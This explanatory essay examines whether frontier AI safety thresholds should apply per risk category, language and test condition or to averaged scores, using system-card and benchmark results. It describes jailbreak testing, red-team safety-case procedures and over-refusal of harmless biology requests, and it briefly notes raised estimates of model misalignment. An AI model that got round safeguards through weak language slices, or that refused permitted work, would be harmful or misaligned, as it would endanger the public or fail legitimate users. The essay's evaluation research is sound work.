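# Should frontier AI safety thresholds apply to each risk category, language and test condition, or to an overall score?

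## What do frontier safety thresholds measure, and what is a slice?

A frontier safety framework is a set of rules that an AI company publishes for its strongest models. It lists the severe dangers the company will test for, describes how capable a model must be before each danger becomes serious, and commits the company to a response, which may be stronger safeguards, a delay or no release. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023 under the name Responsible Scaling Policy. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write such rules, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

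Most of these frameworks deal with catastrophes rather than everyday errors. The dangers METR found in them most often were help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Some companies add others, such as a model that copies itself from server to server or one that can manipulate people on a large scale. Google published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April 2026. Anthropic (2026) calls its policy voluntary and revises it often. Version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, was the third new version in ten weeks.

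Every framework needs thresholds, which are points set in advance at which the company must take further action. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes several kinds. A compute threshold is an amount of computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and size of a harm. Aviation regulators set such limits for catastrophic failures per flight hour, but they have accident records to work from, which AI developers lack. An outcome-based threshold starts from an intolerable event and the scenarios that could lead to it. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. Most companies have settled on this kind as a compromise, since ability is a better guide to danger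 than computing power and easier to measure than risk. The Forum left open how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold, which is much of the difficulty in using one.

### One model, from threat to release

Claude Mythos 5.1 is a useful example because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model on September 1, 2026, covers each step. Anthropic sells the model in two forms with identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in those areas, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the successors it announced in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

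The process begins with a threat model, a plausible path from the AI system to a catastrophe. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. In the first, CB-1, people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, use the model to make and deploy a known type of weapon. In the second, CB-2, a well-funded team develops a new type of weapon, using the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. Each threat model has its own capability threshold, which Anthropic defines in words rather than numbers. For CB-1, the model must be able to "significantly help" people with basic technical training.

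The numbers come in with the tests. Anthropic ran three automated ones for CB-1 and set a score for each above which it would call the result notable:

- Two long virology tasks required the model to design the whole process of acquiring a pathogen. The mark was 0.80, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87.
- A multiple-choice virology test included questions about images. The mark was the average of human experts, 0.221, and the model scored 0.58.
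- A third test required DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and also slip past the screening that gene synthesis companies carry out. The mark for even "low concern" was success on all five grading criteria for all ten pathogens. The model managed it for one.

Specialists also worked with the model on attack scenarios and rated how much it helped. From all the evidence, Anthropic concluded that the model may have crossed the CB-1 threshold. It acknowledged that full confidence was hard to reach, so it treated the threshold as crossed as a precaution. It decided that the model had not crossed CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. It still kept the wider restrictions on sensitive biology research that it had applied to the previous model, although its findings did not require them.

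Those safeguards include classifiers (automatic filters that screen conversations as they happen), payments to outsiders who report weaknesses, rapid responses to new ways around the filters, and security against theft of the weights. The danger that remains after these safeguards is called the residual risk. Anthropic judged it "low, but still not negligible" for this category and released the model.

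Other developers work in a similar order. In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google starts with threat modelling, then assesses capability levels, turns to outside testing and draws a conclusion. Companies differ more over what they require when a model crosses a threshold. Some frameworks prescribe a set of safeguards for each threshold, as the Frontier Model Forum explained in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), while others require a second assessment of the overall risk after the safeguards are in place.

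### High scores that are bad, and low scores that are bad

The virology tests measure what the model can do, so a high score is a sign of danger. Some capability tests check for a bottleneck skill, one whose absence now stops most would-be attackers; the usual example is laboratory technique. Others measure uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task. The Forum described the direct way to measure uplift, which is to have novices attempt a harmless simulation of the task, some with the model and some without. If 10 in 100 succeeded without the model and 25 in 100 succeeded with it (invented figures), the uplift would be 15 percentage points.

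Trials like that are slow, so companies also ask experts for ratings. On Anthropic's scale, 0 means nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches, 2 means specific help that saves an expert significant time, and 4 means rare insights that only a world-leading expert could give. The biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median rating of 2.

Refusals can make a capable model look harmless in tests, because a model that declines a question about viruses gets the same mark as one that does not know the answer. Anthropic therefore took several of its scores from a "helpful-only" version, an earlier snapshot of the model without the training that makes it refuse, though even that version sometimes refused. Using such a version is part of elicitation, the effort to draw out the most a model can do through prompts, tools, further training or repeated attempts.

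A safeguard test measures how well a model's protections hold when someone tries to misuse it, so a low score signals danger, unlike in a capability test. The most common measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model turns down. If a separate filter provides the protection, the measure is the share of requests that the filter blocks. A safeguard threshold is the level that the chosen measure must reach. The Forum's guide covers only capability tests and leaves out methods for judging new safeguards.

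A safeguard figure means little unless the reader knows which attacks the testers tried. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported in July 2026 that a new classifier blocked a certain jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, in over 99% of cases. That jailbreak had prompted the US government to impose export controls on the models, so the figure mattered, but it doesn't show how well the classifier blocks other techniques.

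A high refusal rate is also not enough by itself, because a model that refused everything would score 100%. When Anthropic launched the first Fable model in June 2026, it had a weaker model answer queries on some risky topics. The company acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that these safeguards, which were triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, would sometimes catch harmless requests. Two months later, it cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce these false alarms, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Any refusal threshold therefore needs to be paired with a measure of how often the model refuses harmless requests. Otherwise, a company could meet the threshold by refusing biologists' harmless requests too.

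The worst result on a capability test is the highest score, while the worst on a safeguard test is the lowest refusal rate. Some testers instead report the attack success rate, the share of attacks that get through, for which the highest value is the worst. Testing with little effort makes the model look safer on both kinds of test, because the model appears less capable of harm and its safeguards appear more reliable than they are.

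The word "all" can likewise make a rule lenient or strict. Anthropic's DNA test raised concern only if the model succeeded with all ten pathogens, which is lenient because a model that succeeded with nine would have stayed below the threshold. Requiring refusals to reach some minimum in all ten languages tested would be strict, because a model would fail if it fell short in just one.

### Slices

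A slice is a set of test results that share a feature of the request, the person making it or the way the tester ran the test. Most of the argument over thresholds concerns three kinds of slice.

The first is the risk category, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. A model's results can differ considerably between categories. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk from automated AI research as low. It also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour from very low to low. Misaligned behaviour is conduct that conflicts with what the model's developers intend. In a test of automated influence campaigns, the helpful-only version scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called that result inconclusive because the test no longer distinguished between strong models and its targets were simulated people.

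Results can also be sliced by language. Anthropic notes in the same document that the quality of Claude's output varies by language. Dangerous ability and refusals may not vary together, and the worrying case is a model that refuses less in some language but remains almost as capable in it.

The third kind of slice is the elicitation method, which includes the number of attempts, whether the prompt is a jailbreak, and whether the model has web search. Small changes in method can reorder models. Anthropic updated its image-based virology test so that newer models could use their settings for longer reasoning. On the updated test, Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.55. On the old test, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. These differences are small, and Anthropic does not regard them as meaningful for the CB-1 threat, but if a rule set a cut-off at 0.57, the choice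 of test would determine which model exceeded it.

Testers can also separate results in many other ways, such as by modality (text or images), the user's age, or the length of the conversation. Mythos 5.1 handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than recent Claude models did, but in longer conversations it performed about as well as Mythos 5. Results can also differ by product. On claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, standing instructions to the model improved its handling of harmful requests, both single ones and those in longer conversations. Slices can overlap, so a request in Swahili for a toxin recipe, made late in a long conversation with a photograph attached, belongs to at least four of them (language, risk category, conversation length and modality).

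### From attempts to a release decision

An aggregation rule turns these results into a yes or a no. A company usually has more than one, because it combines results at several levels. The biology assessment of Mythos 5.1 shows how much the rule can change from the lower levels to the higher ones.

| What goes in | What comes out | How Anthropic combined it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Score on a task or criterion | Mean over all trials, in the image-based virology and DNA tests |
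| Tasks or expert ratings | Result of a test | Each long virology task against 0.80; all criteria for all pathogens in the DNA test; median of the biology experts' ratings |
| Tests | Verdict on a threat model | Judgement over the whole set of tests |
| Verdicts | Release decision | A separate finding for each threat model, with safeguards to match |

How results are combined matters even within one row. Two chemistry experts judged the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, which is a 3 on the uplift scale, and a third gave it 0. The median of these ratings is 3 and the mean is 2. On this scale, a 3 means that using the model is like consulting an expert, and a 2 means that it saves an expert some time. The DNA test combines results in two ways. Anthropic averaged the scores on individual criteria over all trials, but it counted one pathogen as cleared, the only one, even though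 Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for it only once.

The step from test results to a verdict is the least mechanical. Mythos 5.1 scored above the mark on the virology tests and far below it on the DNA test, and no formula determined the verdict. Anthropic weighed the results "alongside the broader evaluation portfolio" and had also lost confidence in the DNA test, which it plans to drop. When the next model came out, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz criticized this step in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). He agreed that the new model had not crossed CB-2 and thought that most such decisions turn out well, but he called them a matter of "vibes" and asked what higher score would have changed the verdict. The question is fair because, without an answer, an outsider cannot tell whether a strong result on one test would have decided the verdict or been cancelled out by weak results elsewhere.

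That cancelling, in which a good result in one slice makes up for a bad result in another, is called offsetting. A mean-based rule allows it because the rule compares the average over slices with one threshold. A worst-case rule prevents it by comparing only the most dangerous slice with a common threshold. A per-slice floor also prevents it, by setting a separate minimum safety result for each slice and requiring the model to meet all of them. A company can also forbid offsetting at one level and allow it at the level below. For example, it may require a separate verdict for every risk category but base each verdict on a refusal rate averaged over twenty languages. Good results in the other languages can then hide a failure in one language before anyone compares the categories.

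Which of these rules would let a model pass even though it fails badly on an important slice? How much extra testing would the stricter rules require, and how many more false alarms and refusals of harmless requests would they cause?

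## How can the same results pass one rule and fail another?

In this invented example, a company tests three models with harmful requests about biology and cybersecurity in English, Chinese and Swahili, which makes six slices. The table gives the percentage of requests each model refuses.

| Model | Biology, English | Biology, Chinese | Biology, Swahili | Cyber, English | Cyber, Chinese | Cyber, Swahili |
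|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99 | 98 | 62 | 98 | 97 | 94 |
| B | 92 | 91 | 90 | 90 | 89 | 88 |
| C | 97 | 96 | 96 | 88 | 87 | 86 |

Model A does better than the other two in every slice except Swahili biology, where it answers 38% of the harmful requests. Model B performs about equally well everywhere. Model C is strict in biology and looser in cybersecurity.

### Five rules

Let r₁, r₂, …, rₙ be the refusal rates in n slices, and let t be the threshold. In the weighted mean, each slice has a weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1.

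| Rule | A model passes if | Threshold | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | (r₁ + … + rₙ) / n ≥ t | 90 | 91.3, pass | 90.0, pass | 91.7, pass |
| Mean weighted by usage | w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ ≥ t | 90 | 98.2, pass | 90.9, pass | 92.4, pass |
| Worst case | min(r₁, …, rₙ) ≥ t | 85 | 62, fail | 88, pass | 86, pass |
| Per-slice floors | rᵢ ≥ tᵢ for every slice i | 95 for biology, 85 for cyber | fail | fail | pass |
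| Average of the worst third | mean of the lowest n/3 rates ≥ t | 85 | 78.0, fail | 88.5, pass | 86.5, pass |

Model A falls 28 points short of 90 in Swahili biology, but it passes under the plain mean because it exceeds 90 by a total of 36 points in the other five slices. It would fail under the worst-case rule even if it refused every request in those five.

Model B's result changes when each slice has its own floor. Its lowest slice score is higher than the other two models' lowest scores, but it misses the biology floor by three to five points in all three languages. If every slice has the same floor, this is the same as a worst-case rule.

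The last rule in the table comes from finance, where conditional value at risk is the average loss in the worst share of cases. Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, applied it to groups of people, using the gap between a model's result for each group and its average result. For safeguards, the natural quantity is the failure rate, fᵢ = 100 − rᵢ. If q is the share of slices that counts as the tail, the formula is:

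CVaR = (1/q) × the largest sum of wᵢfᵢ over any set of slices whose weights add up to at most q

With six equally weighted slices, q = 1/6 gives the score on the worst slice and q = 1 gives the plain mean. The choice of q can determine whether A passes. At a threshold of 85%, A fails with q = 1/2, because its refusal rate averages 84.3% over the worst three slices, but passes with q = 2/3, because the average over the worst four is 87.8%.

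The rules in the table also use different thresholds. A model's worst slice is never better than its mean, so a worst-case rule is at least as strict as a mean-based rule with the same threshold. With a threshold of 90, all three models would fail the worst-case rule. In a capability test, where high scores are dangerous, the worst slice is the one with the highest score, and a model passes by scoring below the threshold.

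### Weights and merged slices

The usage weights in the table assume that 90% of requests are in English, 9% in Chinese and 1% in Swahili, each split equally between biology and cybersecurity. A's average refusal rate is 98.5% in English, 97.5% in Chinese and 78% in Swahili, so its weighted mean is 0.90 × 98.5 + 0.09 × 97.5 + 0.01 × 78 = 98.2. This puts A almost six points ahead of C, whereas it was slightly behind under the plain mean. Swahili biology has a weight of only 0.5%, so A would still score 97.9 even if it refused none of those requests.

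Averaging only the worst results doesn't solve this problem if they are selected as a share of traffic. The worst tenth of A's traffic has an average refusal rate above 95%, because it contains nine Chinese requests for every Swahili one.

Leaving a slice out of an average gives it a weight of zero. *Yuvion LLM* (2026), a report on a language model for content and AI safety, gives two averages for one of its robustness benchmarks, one covering every risk category and one leaving out spam and flooding. Publishing both is good practice because readers can see how much the omitted category changes the average. Averages can also hide grading errors. In a small pilot in Reynolds's *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), an AI judge agreed with the author's labels in 66.7% to 98.1% of cases, depending on the type of label, but in none of the cases the author had marked as risky.

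Merging slices can hide a failure even under a strict rule. If the company averages the three languages with equal weight, A's biology result is (99 + 98 + 62) / 3 = 86.3 and its cybersecurity result is 96.3. Both are above 85, so A now passes the worst-case rule without any change in its behaviour, but it still misses the biology floor of 95. If the company weights the languages by usage instead, A's biology result rises to 98.5 and it passes the biology floor too.

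Merging slices can raise the worst result but never lower it, because the average of several slices lies between the lowest and the highest. A company's promise to judge each slice separately therefore means little until the company defines the slices.

Splitting the results by one feature at a time may not be enough. A's refusal rate is 86.3% for biology as a whole and 78% for Swahili as a whole, but 62% for biology in Swahili. Monteiro Paes and colleagues make the same point about people, whose treatment may depend on a combination of sex, race and age. But k features with at least two values each produce at least 2ᵏ groups, and the amount of test data needed to check the worst group grows with the number of groups.

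### Who chooses the slice?

If the company receives 10,000 harmful requests in fixed proportions w₁, …, wₙ, the expected number its model will answer is 10,000 × (w₁f₁ + … + wₙfₙ), with the failure rates f₁, …, fₙ written as fractions. The sum in parentheses is the weighted mean of the failure rates, so a weighted mean of refusal rates is the correct guide to how many requests the model will answer. With the usage weights above, A would answer about 180 requests, C about 760 and B about 910.

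The weights need to be based on the mix of harmful requests rather than all requests. If 1% of ordinary conversations are in Swahili, the share of misuse attempts in Swahili could be higher or lower.

Now suppose that all the requests come from attackers who know the failure rates and can pick any slice. They choose the proportions p₁, …, pₙ, and the share of their requests that succeeds is p₁f₁ + … + pₙfₙ. This is a weighted average of the failure rates, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and it equals the largest when the attackers send everything to the weakest slice. The result then depends only on each model's worst slice. A would answer 3,800 of the 10,000 requests, C 1,400 and B 1,200, which reverses the order of the three models.

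In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) used the same argument to train models meant to perform well under any mixture of the groups in their training data. The worst mixture always consists of a single group, so they could train the model on whichever group had the highest expected loss.

Real attackers often know less than this, or can't use every slice. Conditional value at risk describes some of these attackers. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) defines it as the worst average that anyone can produce by changing the groups' weights, if no weight may grow by more than a fixed factor, which is 1/q in the notation above. With q = 1/3 and six equal slices, attackers can triple a slice's share of the requests, from a sixth to a half. Against A, they would send half their requests in Swahili biology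 and half in Swahili cybersecurity, and 22% would succeed, which corresponds to the 78.0 in the table.

Most products probably face a mixture of people. Let a be the share of harmful requests that comes from attackers who pick the weakest slice, while the rest arrive in the usual proportions. The expected failure rate is:

(1 − a) × weighted mean of the failure rates + a × largest failure rate

With the usage weights, model A answers the fewest harmful requests when a is below about 19%, model C when a is between about 19% and 43%, and model B when a is higher. Identifying the safest model therefore requires an estimate of who is trying to misuse it.

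Statisticians use similar mixtures when they distrust their own assumptions. Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, describe one that gives most of the weight to the statistician's best model and the rest to other possibilities, usually with a limit on how extreme these may be. A company could also replace the all-knowing attackers in the formula with limited ones, and would then use a weighted sum of the mean and the worst-share average. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) gives this sum as one way to aggregate a classifier's risks.

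#### When some failures are worse than others

So far every answered request has counted equally. If an answer in slice i does harm hᵢ and the proportion of requests in each slice is fixed, the expected harm per request is the sum of wᵢhᵢfᵢ. If attackers choose their requests to do as much harm as possible, it is the largest value of hᵢfᵢ.

This gives a reason for setting different floors. Suppose the company wants to keep the expected harm per request below H whichever slice the attackers choose. Then hᵢfᵢ has to be at most H in every slice, and so the refusal rate has to satisfy:

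rᵢ ≥ 100 − H/hᵢ

The more harmful an answer is, the higher the floor has to be. Floors of 95 for biology and 85 for cybersecurity allow failure rates of 5% and 15%, which makes sense if a harmful answer about biology does three times as much harm as one about cybersecurity. If it did ten times as much, the biology floor would have to be 98.5 to match a cybersecurity floor of 85, and C would fail as well. Setting the two floors therefore implies a judgement about relative harm, even if the company never states it.

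Attackers may also have aims of their own. *Securing Infrastructure Facilities* (2018) models an attacker who targets the facilities with the highest expected payoff and stays away if none is worth attacking. *Multi-dimensional Network Security Game* (2022) gives each target a weight and assumes an attacker who is usually after profit. A profit-seeking criminal may ignore a weak biology slice and use a somewhat stronger cybersecurity slice that pays better. The company needs to know the attackers' payoffs to predict where they will attack, and the harm to everyone else to judge how bad the outcome would be.

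Which rule is appropriate depends on assumptions about the attackers, and companies can write those assumptions down. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, guidance from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recommends that developers state what their safeguards must achieve, which threat actors they are considering and what they assume. A threshold based on the mean could be reasonable for a safeguard aimed at people who ask once in their own language, but it would be hard to defend for one aimed at people who will try every language until one works.

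### The case for the mean

The mean reflects changes that a worst-case rule misses. Suppose B's refusal rate fell to 88% in every slice. Its worst-case result would still be 88%, but it would now answer 12% of harmful requests instead of 10%, or 20,000 more per million if the requests were spread evenly over the slices. A worst-case rule can also miss improvements, so a developer that cares only about its worst-case result has no reason to work on any slice except the weakest. The mean also uses every test request, while the worst-case result may depend on a few dozen and be partly due to chance.

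Another advantage of a threshold for total harm is that it limits what people want to prevent. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer could use one. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a certain use. The claim in this example is that the expected large-scale harm from an AI assistant with safeguards will not exceed a certain amount.

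In this procedure, the developer first pays a group of people, called a red team, to try to get past the safeguards. It records how long each of them takes to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests, and adds time for obstacles such as account bans. It then estimates how long novices would keep trying and how their chance of causing harm grows with the time they put in. The developer combines these estimates to get the expected harm with the assistant available, then subtracts the harm expected without it. If the difference, which is the assistant's estimated risk, is above the threshold, the developer doesn't release the assistant.

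This is a strong argument for adding up harm, but it gives little support to averaging refusal rates over slices. The red team in this procedure tries to make the estimated risk as high as possible, and it can take the requests in any order and send any input. If safeguards are weak in one language, a good red team will find that weakness and get answers quickly, which will raise the estimate of total harm. Clymer and colleagues average over people who can each look for the weakest point, whereas a plain mean over languages assumes that attackers spread themselves evenly across languages and learn nothing from their failures.

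### The case for the worst case

The worst-case rule has a long history in statistics. In 1950, Abraham Wald proposed ranking decision rules by their worst possible expected loss, a criterion called minimax, which *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (2025) summarises. Statisticians usually find a minimax rule by treating the problem as a game in which one player chooses a decision and the other, called Nature, chooses the state of the world that causes the greatest loss.

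*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) explains that if that game has an equilibrium, the minimax decision is also the best average decision for one particular set of probabilities, called the least favourable prior. Seen this way, the worst-case rule and the weighted mean differ only in where the weights come from. The company takes the weights for a mean from past use or picks them itself, while an opponent picks the weights for the worst case. Against model A, the opponent puts all the weight on Swahili biology.

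Watson and Holmes object that a minimax decision-maker treats every situation with "extreme pessimism". The rule assumes that Nature reacts to each decision in the most harmful way, regardless of the evidence about which states are plausible. This objection is serious when the uncertainty is about the weather or measurement error, which don't adapt to hurt anyone. It is weaker for misuse, because people can test the safeguards and tell others what worked.

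Evidence about such people is also scarce. *On Game-Theoretic Risk Management (Part One)* (2015) argues that decisions based on probabilities need data, which defenders usually lack when they face unknown attackers. It concedes that minimax may be too pessimistic compared with a better-informed decision. If a company has good data on who tries to misuse its model and how, it has a reason to rely somewhat more on the mean.

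#### Weak points

Economists have studied the same choice in computer security. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses a city's defences to distinguish three ways that several people's work can determine a system's reliability. If the strength of the wall depends on the builders' combined effort, only the total matters. If the wall varies in height and the enemy can attack anywhere, the lowest point matters. If there are several walls, one behind another, only the highest wall matters.

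A model's safeguards can involve the last two cases at once. Within a slice, an attacker may have to get past both the model's refusals and a separate filter, so one strong layer can make up for a weak one. Strength in one slice usually doesn't make up for weakness in another, since a filter that works well in English won't stop a request in Swahili if it can't read Swahili. *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* (2015) describes the same weakness in computer networks, where an attacker can compromise an interconnected system by taking over its least protected node.

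The choice of rule depends largely on whether one success is enough to cause the harm. In a Colonel Blotto game, two players divide limited resources over several contests, and the player who commits more to a contest wins it. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) explains that each player's payoff in the classic version is the total value of the contests won. It treats all-or-nothing outcomes, such as the failure of a whole network, as an extension with a different objective. Harms from AI differ in a similar way. The damage from spam grows with the number of messages, so the total is a sensible measure. But one answer containing complete instructions for a weapon may be enough to do the damage, in any language the attacker can translate.

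Protecting every weak point is expensive. Varian shows that the best level of reliability, after accounting for costs, is lower when it depends on the weakest link than when it depends on total effort, because everyone has to contribute instead of only the person who can do it most cheaply. When people's costs differ, weakest-link systems also become less reliable as more people join, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with very high costs. A company faces a similar problem when it adds languages to its product and some are hard to protect. But in Varian's model, if an attack costs the attacker more, relative to the gain, than defence costs the defender, the attacker gives up and the defender needs only enough effort to keep deterring attacks. A floor well below 100% may therefore be enough.

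*Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022), a survey, warns that training for the best average can lead to very uneven performance across subgroups. Sagawa and colleagues found this in an image classifier trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed waterbirds against a land background. The model was right 97.3% of the time on average but only 60.0% in its worst group. When the researchers trained for the worst group instead, and also limited how closely the model could fit its training examples, it scored 84.6% in that group and 96.6% on average.

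On a second task, recognising hair colour in photographs of celebrities, the same method raised accuracy for the worst group from 41.1% to 86.7% and lowered average accuracy from 94.8% to 93.5%. Training for the worst group made no difference on this task without the limit on fitting. The loss in average accuracy was small on both tasks. Improving refusals could have a larger downside, because a developer might strengthen a weak slice by blocking harmless requests there too.

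Sagawa and colleagues also warn that trying to protect a model against every conceivable distribution of data can make it overly pessimistic, because it is trained for implausible cases. They instead defined a few groups based on what they already knew about misleading patterns in the data. A worst-case rule for AI safety needs similar limits. If testers keep dividing the results, they will eventually find a slice in which any model fails, possibly one that no attacker would ever use.

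### Limiting the worst case, then comparing averages

A company can set a limit on the worst case and use the mean to choose among the options that meet it. Hodges and Lehmann (1952) proposed this for statistics in general in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*. They first find the lowest maximum risk that any procedure can achieve and allow a fixed amount above it. Among the procedures within that limit, they choose the one with the lowest average risk, weighted by probabilities guessed from experience.

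In the example, B has the lowest maximum failure rate, at 12%. If the company allows two points more, C also qualifies, and the method selects C because its average failure rate is lower than B's. A would qualify only if the allowance were at least 26 points. However, the method only chooses the best available option, and every option might be too dangerous to release, so a safety threshold also needs a fixed limit.

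Another way is to give worse groups more weight, but with a penalty for unequal weights. In *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, Cao and Li (2026) choose the weights that make the average loss across groups, minus this penalty, as high as possible. If the penalty is zero, the result is the worst group's loss, and if it is very large, the result is close to the plain mean. This is convenient for training but suits a release threshold less well, because good results in some groups can still partly offset bad results in others, and the size of the penalty is hard to explain to anyone who has to rely on the verdict.

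Fixed limits are easier to explain. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) uses them to judge the actions that language models recommend to operators of industrial plants, such as a chemical reactor with a cooling fault. Each recommendation has to pass five checks, including whether the evidence supports it, whether the model has the authority to propose it and whether its physical consequences are acceptable. A recommendation that fails any check gets no overall score, and the benchmark ranks only the rest by usefulness. Misra and colleagues have applied the design to just two simulated plants so far, and they don't present a pass as proof that a plant or a model is safe.

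## Does the choice of rule change the verdict on real models?

Several published evaluations give both an overall score and a breakdown, so the rules can be tried on real models. The pass marks below are invented, and the verdicts and re-rankings based on them are new calculations from the published scores. The exception is MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark, which has its own grading scale.

### Twenty models with the same weak spot

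In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2025) tested 20 commercial models in May and June 2025. The study covers ten domains, including misinformation, self-harm and illegal activities, each with a short written policy. Software from Aymara, the company where Contreras works, generated 25 prompts per domain designed to elicit answers that break the policy. An AI judge marked each answer safe or unsafe, and its labels matched a human rater's on 93% of a sample. Contreras dropped 24 prompts that the judge had scored inconsistently, which left 226.

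Across all models and domains, 73.2% of answers were safe on average. Claude Haiku 3.5 had the highest average, 86.2%, but scored only 45.5% on privacy and impersonation. None of the 20 models gave safe answers to even half of the prompts in that domain.

| Model | Mean | Lowest domain | Mean of at least 80 | Every domain at least 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 86.2 | 45.5 | pass | pass |
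| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.0 | 31.8 | pass | fail |
| GPT 4.1 | 85.5 | 31.8 | pass | fail |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.5 | 40.9 | fail | pass |
| Grok 3 | 68.7 | 40.9 | fail | pass |

Six of the twenty models pass if their mean score has to reach 80. None pass if every domain has to reach 80, or even 50. Three pass if every domain has to reach 40, and they rank first, eighth and thirteenth by mean score. Only Claude Haiku 3.5 passes both this rule and the 80-point mean rule.

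Grok 3 beats Claude Sonnet 4 on the worst-case rule by only two answers, with nine safe answers out of 22 (40.9%) against seven (31.8%). The weak domain's policy forbids any content falsely attributed to a real person, but Contreras suggests that developers may regard impersonating public figures as satire or creative writing. If they do, a worst-case rule mostly tests whether developers agree with one strict policy. Separate floors would let a company set a lower floor for this domain, though it would have to defend that choice. Without the domain, Claude Haiku 3.5 would average 90.7%.

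### Five chatbots, four kinds of test

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) reports results for seven models. Five answer questions about text and images, and the other two, Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5, generate images. The text tests consisted of standard safety benchmarks, jailbreaks, a multilingual test and questions based on regulations.

The first part used five benchmarks. ALERT and SORRY-Bench contain harmful requests of many kinds, and StrongREJECT contains requests for forbidden instructions. Flames tests values in Chinese. BBQ is a multiple-choice test of social bias. A model fails if, for example, it answers without evidence that the older of two people is the one out of touch with technology.

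The table applies three rules to the results. The floors in the last column are 90 for StrongREJECT, 40 for BBQ and 70 for the other three benchmarks.

| Model | Mean | Lowest benchmark | Mean of at least 80 | Every benchmark at least 70 | Separate floors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6 | 79.0 (Flames) | pass | pass | pass |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1 | 74.0 (Flames) | pass | pass | pass |
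| Doubao 1.8 | 82.1 | 71.0 (BBQ) | pass | pass | fail |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.2 | 45.0 (BBQ) | pass | fail | pass |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6 | 58.3 (StrongREJECT) | fail | fail | fail |

The verdicts on Doubao 1.8 and Qwen3-VL swap between the last two columns. Qwen3-VL tied with GPT-5.2 for the best score on StrongREJECT, at 96.7%, while Doubao 1.8 scored 75%. A company worried about dangerous instructions would prefer Qwen3-VL, and one worried about discrimination would prefer Doubao 1.8. Both models pass when judged by their mean scores, so that rule doesn't show the difference between them.

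Qwen3-VL's 45% may also make it look weaker than it is. Ma and colleagues first made three of the benchmarks, including BBQ, harder by removing prompts that were easy for another Qwen model. Related models often fail on the same questions, so the remaining prompts could have been especially hard for Qwen3-VL.

#### Jailbreaks

For the second part, Ma and colleagues applied 30 known jailbreaks to each of 100 harmful requests. GPT-5.2 did best, with 54.3% of its responses judged safe, but it withstood all 30 jailbreaks on only 6% of the requests. That figure was 4% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 2% for Gemini 3 Pro and 0% for the other two models. Different judges produced the two sets of figures, so the gap between them is approximate.

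The five models rank in the same order on both measures, so a buyer who only wants the most robust model can use either. The choice matters much more for a release threshold, because GPT-5.2 would pass a 50% threshold on the average but miss it by 44 points on the stricter measure.

Averages over languages can be just as misleading. Under one of the attacks, Grok 4.1 Fast was safe 97% of the time in English and 3% of the time in Chinese. The mean is 50%, which is far from the rate in either language.

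The two image generators also did worse under attack. Nano Banana Pro fell from 60% safe on ordinary tests to 54%, and Seedream 4.5 fell from 47.9% to 19.7%. GPT-5.2 was safe 97.2% of the time in attacks that combined images with text, far above its result for text alone. The image attacks were ready-made prompts, whereas some of the text attacks adapted to the model's replies over several turns. The difference between modalities may therefore partly reflect the strength of the attacks.

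#### Languages, regulations and a combined score

In the multilingual part, which covered 18 languages, Ma and colleagues asked the models to judge whether prompts and responses written by others were safe, but did not measure refusals. They scored the judgements with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls if a model misses unsafe text or flags safe text.

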